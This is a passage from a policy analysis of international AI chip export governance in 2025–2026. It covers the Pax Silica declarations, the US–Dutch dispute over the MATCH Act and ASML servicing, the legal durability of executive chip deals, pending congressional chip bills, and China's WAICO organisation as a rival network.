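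The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about two pages long and covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. It sets out the signatories' beliefs and intentions. They will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and will take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each signatory's policy unchanged. The declaration sets up no secretariat, voting rule or procedure for admitting members. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, it attaches no licence terms to the promise of access, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in March 2026.

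The wording seems to have become a little less focused on the United States over time. The text printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* after the launch includes a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. The copy on a Lithuanian government website does not include that paragraph.

Membership of Pax Silica grew quickly. The Netherlands joined on 24 June 2026 (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*). Germany signed in the same week, and the European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, 2026, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*). By August there were 25 signatories. Taiwan, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips, has endorsed the principles without signing.

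At the June meeting, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. It commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

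The third text is more specific and has fewer signatories. On 15 November 2026 ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The signatories adopted common definitions of what needs protection. According to Radar Digital, sensitive technologies include software, components, knowledge and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks, and critical infrastructure includes the energy, transport and communications networks on which the supply chain depends.

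The ten also proposed five working groups, which Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) lists as innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The declaration does not specify how members will carry out or fund this work. In March the State Department had announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had provided or how much had been spent.

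### Five questions for each group

| Question | CoCom | Wassenaar | Chip 4 | 2023 controls | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No treaty, but members applied its decisions in national law | No treaty, and members apply its lists in national law | No | Only through each country's own rules | No |
| Who decides? | All members, on lists and sensitive exports | All members on lists, each state on exports | Nobody, since it only held talks | Each government, after American pressure | Each member for itself, while the United States convenes |
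| Do members owe duties to one another? | Yes, to seek consent | Yes, to exchange information | No | None published | So far only to cooperate in general terms |
| Can China join? | No, it was a target | In principle, if every member agrees | No | There is nothing to join | No text forbids it, but the group's purpose does |
| Does it deal with AI risk? | No | No | No | Only by slowing China's chip production | Theft and attacks on infrastructure, but not the safety of models |

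Pax Silica's informality (the first row) matters less than its critics tend to suppose. CoCom was also informal, and it restricted trade for more than forty years. It worked as well as it did because members had to ask the others before selling restricted goods. Pax Silica has no comparable requirement, and turning its declarations into a treaty would not create one unless the treaty also gave members some say over each other's decisions.

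None of Pax Silica's texts names China, but much of their language is plainly about it, such as the references to overcapacity and dumping. In a January 2026 speech at the Hudson Institute, Helberg presented Pax Silica as part of a race in which American-led systems should become "the global default". In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group an "exclusive small circle" and argued that a few countries could not define AI governance for everyone. Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument about governance would hold for any treaty on dangerous AI that had to include China.

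Pax Silica's texts also contain little on AI risk that such a treaty could use. The founding declaration calls for "trustworthy systems" without specifying how to test them. At the June meeting, Helberg mentioned the dangers of AI only briefly, as threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security. Those risks are real, and a group that learned to protect data centres from intruders would help prevent the theft of powerful models' weights. But no working group is assigned to examine what the models can do, and the statement on AI opportunity tends to oppose the regulation that a safety agreement would need.

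### The Dutch and the MATCH Act

The Netherlands attended the founding meeting but declined to sign for six months. *From Pax Americana to Pax Silica* (Gabai, 2026) attributes the delay to Dutch fears of subordinating an EU member's industrial policy to American priorities. Washington dealt with the Dutch directly instead of going through Brussels. Gabai thinks Washington prefers a divided Europe because it is easier to manage, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* gives a similar account. The European Commission's signature in June weakens this reading somewhat, though it came only after the more important negotiation with The Hague was over.

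The main dispute between the two governments continued after the Netherlands joined. On the day it joined, NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that Dutch ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to object to the MATCH Act, under which the United States would extend its controls to chip-making tools from allies that failed to match them. The Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), would leave the United States to set the controls, despite the word "multilateral" in its title, and would give allies 150 days to match them, compared with the 240 days reported for the House version.

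The MATCH Act's sponsors reasonably complain that American toolmakers face stricter rules on sales to China than their foreign competitors do. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by Rep. Baumgartner's office, Senator Pete Ricketts says this "puts American companies last". China can also buy from an ally what it cannot buy from the United States. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes the equipment the bill targets as "chokepoint" tools that adversaries cannot build themselves.

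ASML would bear most of the cost to the Netherlands. It has never shipped its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China, but it has sold many deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines there. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 at 33 percent. (A later IO+ article puts it at about a fifth but doesn't specify the period.) The bill would restrict more DUV sales and the servicing of machines already in China, where ASML has over 300. The company's finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or roughly €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion on the 2025 figures.

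Servicing is also where the bill would have the most effect. Two Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a ban on new sales would come late. Without ASML's maintenance, their factories would produce more defective chips within 12 to 18 months. Washington therefore has a strong reason to insist on restricting servicing, which is also a strong reason for The Hague to refuse.

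The Dutch government says it objects to the method of the US MATCH bill and prefers to judge licences case by case under its own law. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The day before, on a visit to Beijing, the foreign minister had promised to work against the bill (The News International, 2026, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*). Critics of the bill add that Nvidia may still sell some advanced AI chips to China while Congress tells ASML to stop servicing older machines, which fits a tendency among coalition members to treat controls as most urgent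 on goods that others export.

CoCom's members had a similar quarrel in June 1982, when the Reagan administration extended an embargo on Soviet gas pipeline equipment to cover European subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and a court in The Hague ordered an American firm's Dutch subsidiary to deliver embargoed equipment. Washington lifted the measures in November. CoCom survived, partly because its members could return to a procedure they all accepted.

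Pax Silica has not served that purpose. Sjoerdsma planned to take the Dutch case to Washington again in the second week of December 2026, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner supported the Dutch, saying that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Japan has similar interests at stake because the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, but the Dutch and Japanese governments have not objected jointly through Pax Silica, to which both belong. Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill too broad and said that Congress might leave it until 2027, but he expected enough support for some further restriction.

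### A group or a hub with a shared text

Supporters of Pax Silica can point to real changes since 2025. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) reports that Erez Askal, who heads Israel's national AI directorate, called the San Francisco Declaration a milestone in "Collaborative Sovereignty", meaning that members protect their technology together and depend less on outside suppliers. Israel, Qatar and the UAE have signed the same definitions, which would have been hard to imagine a few years ago. Planned investments would combine money from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala. Officials from ten countries now have a reason to meet about technology security, and the earlier history of tariffs and tax suggests that common rules usually start with a public text.

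Some supporters nonetheless accept that the structure is a "hub-and-spoke model". Bean, a fellow at the research institute ORF America, uses the term approvingly in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, because the model lets the United States draw on what each partner does best through individual bilateral agreements. Bean also found few tangible results by mid-2026. They included a training programme with Stanford University and Pax Pass, a pilot project to verify and speed up cargo through Panama, for which the State Department proposed up to $50 million. Real-time cargo data could help to catch smuggled chips, and the plan is to extend the system to other countries, but so far it is an American project that partners may use.

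Gabai accepts that the declarations are non-binding but thinks they create an informal hierarchy. Allies at the top help to design and govern AI infrastructure, while clients below them receive chips and services under rules that others set and can revoke. Gabai thinks the most likely outcome is a tight inner circle of the United States, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, with looser participation by everyone else. The San Francisco Declaration supports the prediction of layers, but not of which countries would be in each. Fewer than half of the members signed it, including Qatar and the UAE but not the Netherlands, the EU or Germany. The inner group therefore includes two buyers of chips but lacks the Netherlands, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced ones. This leaves it poorly placed to become the producer coalition that some writers want as a first step.

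Members' dealings with Washington outside the meetings are more telling. Singapore signed the declaration in the same month that Washington imposed a new licence requirement on it. Qatar settled its chip quota bilaterally with Washington about a week after signing. The draft letter instructing members not to join competing initiatives also suggests that Washington wants them to meet only in its own forum. This does not make the meetings worthless, but membership has not yet given any state a say in a decision that Washington wanted to make.

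The evidence so far suggests that Pax Silica is still a set of bilateral ties to Washington, now with a shared text. That could change fairly easily, and the Wassenaar Arrangement offers a modest model. The working group on technology security could ask members to report which customers they had refused and why, and to consult before serving a customer that another member had turned away. Members that buy chips have few sensitive exports to refuse, but data centre operators in Abu Dhabi, Doha and Singapore do refuse customers who want to rent compute. A company refused in one of these places could no longer simply try the next, and members would for the first time have obligations to each other as well as to Washington.

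## How long executive chip deals last

Members of Pax Silica would need years to make consultation routine, and the chip deals may not last that long. Neither the Senate nor Congress as a whole has voted on any of the deals. How easily a president can end one depends on its legal form, which is partly secret for the Gulf deals.

### The legal forms a deal can take

The United States can put a commitment to another government into a treaty, an executive agreement or a non-binding memorandum. Whichever it chooses, the exporter still needs a licence, or a regulation that makes one unnecessary. A chip deal therefore usually combines a promise between governments with a licence or regulation under American law, and Washington can withdraw either one.

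| Form | How the United States makes it | How the United States can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president ratifies it after two-thirds of the senators present consent | Usually by giving notice under its terms, which presidents have done alone |
| Executive agreement | The president or an agency concludes it, under an act of Congress or the president's own powers | By giving notice, without the Senate |
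| Non-binding memorandum | Officials sign a statement of what they intend to do | By ceasing to follow it, which breaks no international law |
| Regulation | BIS publishes it in the Federal Register | BIS publishes another rule, or suspends or stops enforcing the first |
| Export licence | BIS approves an application, normally for four years | BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice |

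Although treaties are hard to make, leaving them is not especially difficult. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan and President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, both without asking the Senate first. Congress can restrict withdrawal but rarely does. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress.

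Export regulations can change within days. Most American agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it takes effect, but export controls are exempt from that requirement. BIS filed its chip rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. Companies and foreign governments have until 19 January 2027 to comment, according to Morrison Foerster. The Export Control Reform Act also rules out most of the usual ways to challenge an agency's decision in court.

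The chip deals and related agreements belong in different rows of the table. The technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea are non-binding memoranda. G42's first large purchase depended on a licence, and in July 2026 a regulation replaced that requirement with a temporary exemption. Commerce has not published the text of the Qatari deal, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a binding executive agreement or a statement of intent. Congress can find out through the Case-Zablocki Act, which requires the State Department to send it the text of binding agreements and, with some exceptions, to publish them. Since 2023 the Act has also covered non-binding documents that could significantly affect American foreign policy.

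The timing of Qatar's deal gives the country some protection, though the deal's legal form may not. The quota runs through 2028 and President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so Qatar could receive all 300,000 chips before his successor takes office. Qatar will need the next president's cooperation to replace those chips when they become outdated.

### What happens to agreements without the Senate

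In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko (2019) tested whether the form of an American agreement is related to how long it lasts. He used *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list of the country's binding agreements, for the years 1982 to 2012. An agreement that disappears from the list has ended, so the lists show roughly how long each one lasted.

Many of the agreements were still in force in 2012, so their full duration is unknown and a simple average would be misleading. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive. It estimates the *hazard*, the chance that an agreement still in force will end in the next period. Treaties were more durable than executive agreements, even after Nyarko controlled for other characteristics, such as subject.

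A small difference in the rate at which agreements end matters over decades. If, hypothetically, 2 percent of the agreements still in force ended each year for one form and 4 percent for another, about 67 percent of the first group would last twenty years, but only 44 percent of the second.

Nyarko's explanation is that a president must use time and political favours to win Senate consent. A president who expects to abandon a commitment has little reason to make that effort, so the partner can take the choice of a treaty as a sign that the commitment is serious. The difference could also arise because presidents choose treaties for matters that were going to last anyway, and researchers can control statistically only for differences they can measure. An agreement may also leave the list because it has served its purpose, not because it failed.

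Chip deals are probably less durable than the study's findings would suggest. Most of the executive agreements in the study rested on an act of Congress that had authorised that kind of agreement. No act specifically authorises chip deals, although legislation does authorise the export controls from which they grant relief. Any deal that is merely a statement of intent would not be on the State Department's list.

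### The Iran deal

The best-known recent reversal of an American commitment was the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, which had far more international support than any chip deal. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections by the IAEA in return for relief from sanctions. Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union also took part, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal.

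President Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty. The State Department described it as a set of political commitments, neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. Four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Tom Cotton, who organised the letter, later introduced one of the chip bills now before Congress. A separate law gave Congress 60 days to review the deal. Fifty-eight senators voted to bring a resolution of disapproval to a final vote, two fewer than they needed, so the deal survived although most of the Senate opposed it.

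On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Iran nuclear deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The United States restored sanctions in two stages, the second in November. The other participants stayed in the deal, and the EU forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions. Large companies left Iran anyway to keep their access to American banks and customers. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits.

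Multilateral endorsement did not save the Iran nuclear deal, because its main benefit to Iran still passed through a hub that Washington controlled. A chip agreement with thirty signatories would have the same weakness if only the United States could license the chips. Chip partners are better protected in one respect, because a delivered processor keeps working for years after the politics change, whereas sanctions relief had to continue from month to month. Washington can therefore take back less of what it has given under a chip deal, and partners that doubt its promises have good reason to take delivery early.

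### What congressional review could add

Congress already reviews two kinds of sensitive exports, and it could review chip exports in similar ways. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress before concluding a major arms sale. Congress then has 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and a few other close allies, to pass a resolution blocking it. The president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and President Trump vetoed them all. As of 2025, Congress had never stopped a sale this way. Its influence comes mostly from an informal stage before notification, when senior committee members can delay a sale or ask for changes.

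Nuclear agreements under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act face a longer review. The president sends Congress the full text with an assessment of the proliferation risks, and the agreement can take effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a law to block it. If an agreement lacks any of the conditions the Act requires, it can take effect only if Congress approves it.

The UAE went through this procedure in 2009. The Bush administration signed a nuclear agreement with it that January, days before leaving office. The Obama administration negotiated firmer limits on enrichment, signed a new version in May and sent it to Congress. The agreement took effect that December. The change of president delayed it and tightened its terms, but it has since outlasted several administrations.

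Review before an agreement starts does not stop a president from ending it later, and Congress can also disrupt an existing agreement. In 1963 the United States promised to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors for thirty years. In 1978 Congress required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities as a condition of American nuclear exports. India refused, and France took over as supplier in 1982.

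A chip law modelled on section 123 would still help a wider agreement, mainly because Congress would receive the full text of each deal and a risk assessment. If Congress published them, other governments could learn the terms. Partners would also know which members of Congress had objected and why, which is useful when a deal depends on future licences. The Gulf governments might not welcome this disclosure.

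### The Diffusion Rule and the five countries

The Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Some of its requirements were not due to begin until January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Morrison Foerster's lawyers found that companies could not be sure during those 18 months which parts still applied, because the rule had also restated older guidance.

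BIS finally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026 but kept a few provisions, including a licence exception for companies that manufacture chips. It removed the tiers and country quotas, which governments had spent months lobbying over.

Another regulation was suspended even sooner. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to many of their affiliates. Six weeks later, after a trade truce between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, it suspended the new rule for a year. A partner government could conclude that Washington will trade away a general rule, even one about security, in a deal with another country.

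The November 2026 rule that ended the Diffusion Rule also introduced the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted companies headquartered in the United States, and their foreign subsidiaries, if the exporter files certain reports. A Malaysian cloud company and an American one could therefore build neighbouring data centres in Johor, and only the Malaysian company would have to wait for BIS to approve a licence.

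BIS announced the rule on 15 November, the very day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration.

Malaysia had much to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Within days, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to obey the American rule, while he was still asking Washington what it meant. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it was officially informed of the requirements.

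By 1 December, Johari had told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule because it lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He had asked the United States for a list of importers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). This is a reason for the kind of monitoring that the Gulf deals require, and for sharing the results with host governments, which cannot police customers if only Washington and the sellers know their names.

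Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim agreed that chips American companies make in Malaysia would go only to the American market, as the United States wanted. He refused any condition that would stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had told President Trump this in person during a summit in Manila.

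A bilateral deal seems to have protected a partner better than a general rule or group membership did. The UAE, which had a deal and large investments in the United States, won an exemption for its leading AI company in July. Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica without a chip deal, became subject to a new licence requirement in November. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Gulf states had needed licences since 2023 and investigators were already looking at suspected diversion through Southeast Asia. Governments could still take it into account when deciding where to send their negotiators.

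### The Nvidia investigation

A scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, partly explains the timing of the November rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. Members of Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's chips reached China through intermediaries, including the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, and are also asking about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

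Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He told senators he thought smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but insisted that Nvidia itself had followed the export rules. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The investigation has not established that Nvidia broke the law.

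The controversy adds a risk that partner states cannot remove through their own conduct. A scandal about an American supplier can lead to new restrictions on customers in five countries, most of whom had nothing to do with it. The controversy also puts the official whose department grants chip access under pressure to show that he can be strict.

### The bills in the annual defence act

Congress may soon put part of American chip policy into law. Three bills are close to being added to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three by July 2026, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

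On 3 December the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defense package and expected to release its text within days. As of 4 December, neither chamber had passed the final text.

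The sponsors have seen a chip export measure fail before. *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (Washington Technology, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final defence act. Agreement between the leaders of both chambers makes a repeat less likely this year.

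The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The effect on partners depends on whether the final text limits this review to countries of concern. If it also covered the Gulf, future approvals there would face something like the review of arms sales. The bill also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, which would give a firmer legal basis to a restriction that BIS has so far imposed by regulation. Gulf operators could then no longer hope that the next administration would drop it.

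The Chip Security Act concerns US partners more than China, because it would apply to chips that Washington has allowed companies to export. It would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. Exporters would also have to notify the government if they learned of diversion or tampering, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Data centres in Doha, Warsaw and Jakarta could then face the same published requirement, which the chip deals have not achieved, though the requirement would still be American and the reports would go to American officials.

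An industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google has warned that the tracking bill would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". The group has a commercial interest in weaker controls, but buyers may well react as it predicts. Meanwhile, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require foreign "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install software that can track processors for US government audits. Partners could therefore face such monitoring under their purchase contracts even if the bill failed.

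The MATCH Act mainly affects the allies that build chip-making machines. Negotiators have softened the part that the Netherlands feared most, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. That would reduce the immediate cost to ASML but give Washington another licensing decision to use as it chooses.

A fourth proposal has attracted less attention but could matter to a future treaty. In June 2026 two House members, John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, proposed that American cloud companies verify whether certain foreign customers were using data centres in the United States to train AI models. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) presents the bill as a measure against China. The bill would also apply customer checks at home that the United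 States already demands of its Gulf partners, which would remove one of their grounds for complaint.

The November 2026 elections affect this process less than the presidency does, because the Trump administration controls export licensing until January 2029. The outgoing Congress is handling the defence bill, and any bill it does not pass by early January must be reintroduced in the new Congress. New committee chairs could call different witnesses, demand the texts of chip deals or hold up arms sales to a Gulf partner, but they could not make a president keep a deal. To pass a chip law, Congress would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

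### Weak foundations or a reason to want rules

Critics argue that a multilateral regime cannot grow from arrangements that may vanish first. The nuclear precedent suggests how long they might have to last. The United States signed its first nuclear agreements eight years before it first transferred inspections to the IAEA, and fifteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Suppose that a chip deal has a 10 percent chance of ending in any given year. The chance that it lasts eight years is

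0.9⁸ ≈ 43 percent,

and the chance that it lasts fifteen is about 21 percent. Three such deals would do better together. If they ended independently of each other, the chance that at least one survived for eight years would be about 81 percent. But they would probably not be independent, because a single president could end all three in a week.

A wider agreement needs clauses that drafters can copy, and people and companies that know how to follow them. Both can outlast individual deals. BIS kept some provisions of the Diffusion Rule after abandoning the wider scheme, and a data centre that has built a system for checking customers may keep it for commercial reasons after a licence lapses. Secret clauses, such as those in the Qatari deal, are much more likely to disappear with the deal.

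The opposite argument is that unreliable promises make partners want binding rules. Governments that watched Washington publish, ignore and rescind a worldwide rule in 22 months have reason to prefer rules it cannot change alone. Yet the reactions of November 2026 were mostly bilateral. Singapore discussed its own access with Washington, and Malaysia asked for clarification, a list of importers and an exception for Chinese investors. This was sensible because a common rule would take years and data centres under construction need chips now. Unreliable deals may therefore make partners want binding rules but leave them too busy to negotiate any.

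They would also have to believe that the rules would last. The Iran nuclear deal had the Security Council's endorsement and the support of five other powers, but Iran still lost most of the benefits when the United States left. Common chip rules would be more likely to last if other producers had to agree before anyone cut off a compliant member, or if Congress had written the obligation to supply into American law.

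The three bills before Congress would make limits on sales, tracking requirements and pressure on allied toolmakers harder for a future president to remove. None of their reported terms guarantees chips to a partner that meets the conditions. If the bills pass as described, partners will have statutory obligations but will still depend on executive discretion for access to chips. Congress could make that access less discretionary by adding a short provision that requires Commerce to publish its security standard, and to give notice and reasons before it cuts off supply to a country that meets it. An exception for emergencies would let BIS still stop a suspicious shipment at once.

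## American and Chinese technology networks and the prospect of two blocs

Partners that doubt American promises can already get some of what they need from China. Chinese companies build data centres and telecoms networks abroad, rent out cloud computing and publish AI models that anyone can download. In July 2026 China also founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. The American and Chinese networks could develop separate rules, and a state that followed one set might be unable to follow the other.

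### What China offers

China's most widely used AI exports are free models with open weights, which users can adapt and run on their own machines. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models this way. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones.

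Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen don't tie their users to Chinese hardware. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Qwen, and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. Two months later Singapore's national AI programme, which had previously used Meta's Llama, chose Qwen as the basis for a new model of Southeast Asian languages. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore now both belong to Pax Silica.

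Chips are the weakest part of the Chinese offer. A US export-control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. Qatar alone may buy 300,000 American chips through 2028. Chinese output has probably grown since 2025, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was still "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending the administration's chip controls, so his estimate is hardly neutral.

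Washington can also make Huawei's chips risky to buy. BIS warned in May 2025 that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The following week a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of the chips, but the ministry withdrew the statement a day later.

China has been more successful with infrastructure. Its Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of the Belt and Road Initiative, combines Chinese equipment with Chinese loans. Huawei built a national data centre for Senegal on these terms, and in 2021 Senegal's president told ministries to move their data there. Kenya has a similar centre at Konza, south of Nairobi. A government that keeps its records on Huawei's servers has reason to consider Huawei for AI services too, although neither centre was designed to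 train large AI models.

Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. If the other members of China's new organisation shared these places equally, each would get about 27 a year.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister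 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

WAICO is not yet operating. On 6 November, China's legislature approved the agreement to establish it (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. He promised to move the organisation towards operation (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

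SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Its *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 countries that had signed by August. Sixteen are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the members contain nearly half the world's people. The share is closer to 40 percent according to UN population figures, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

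WAICO has some features of a multilateral regime that the chip deals lack. Its founding agreement is public, and any state may apply to join. A Council of members will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. But WAICO has no published monitoring role, and its agreed priorities are training, matching suppliers with customers and supporting the UN's work on AI. Nothing announced so far would let the Council decide what Chinese companies supply or on what terms.

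China has also told prospective members that they will have few obligations. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reports that joining will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary limits on its AI development. These terms make WAICO easy to join, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty meant to limit AI development.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. But WAICO is outside the UN system, and SESEC thinks it could lead members to adopt standards written in China.

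### Two networks with many shared customers

| | American network | Chinese network |
|---|---|---|
| Main supplies | Advanced chips, cloud services and closed models | Open-weight models, telecoms equipment, data centres, loans and training |
| Conditions | Access controls, customer checks, removal of Chinese equipment and often investment | Repayment and contract terms, often confidential, with few published security conditions |
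| Power to cut off supply | Strong over new chips and cloud accounts, weak over chips already delivered | None over downloaded models, some over updates, cloud services, spare parts and minerals |
| Forum for rules | Pax Silica, which the United States convenes | WAICO, which China hosts and which is not yet operating |

China has less power than the United States to cut off access to AI, because it cannot recall a model that a foreign company has copied. It has more power over materials. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic components need, including controls on some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. It suspended those rules a month later as part of a trade truce with Washington.

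The formal groups barely overlap. The 37 WAICO members listed by SESEC include neither Saudi Arabia nor any of the ten states that signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration. But Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five countries that BIS put under new licence requirements in November, have joined WAICO. Membership probably does not explain those requirements, since the other two countries, Singapore and Thailand, are not on SESEC's list.

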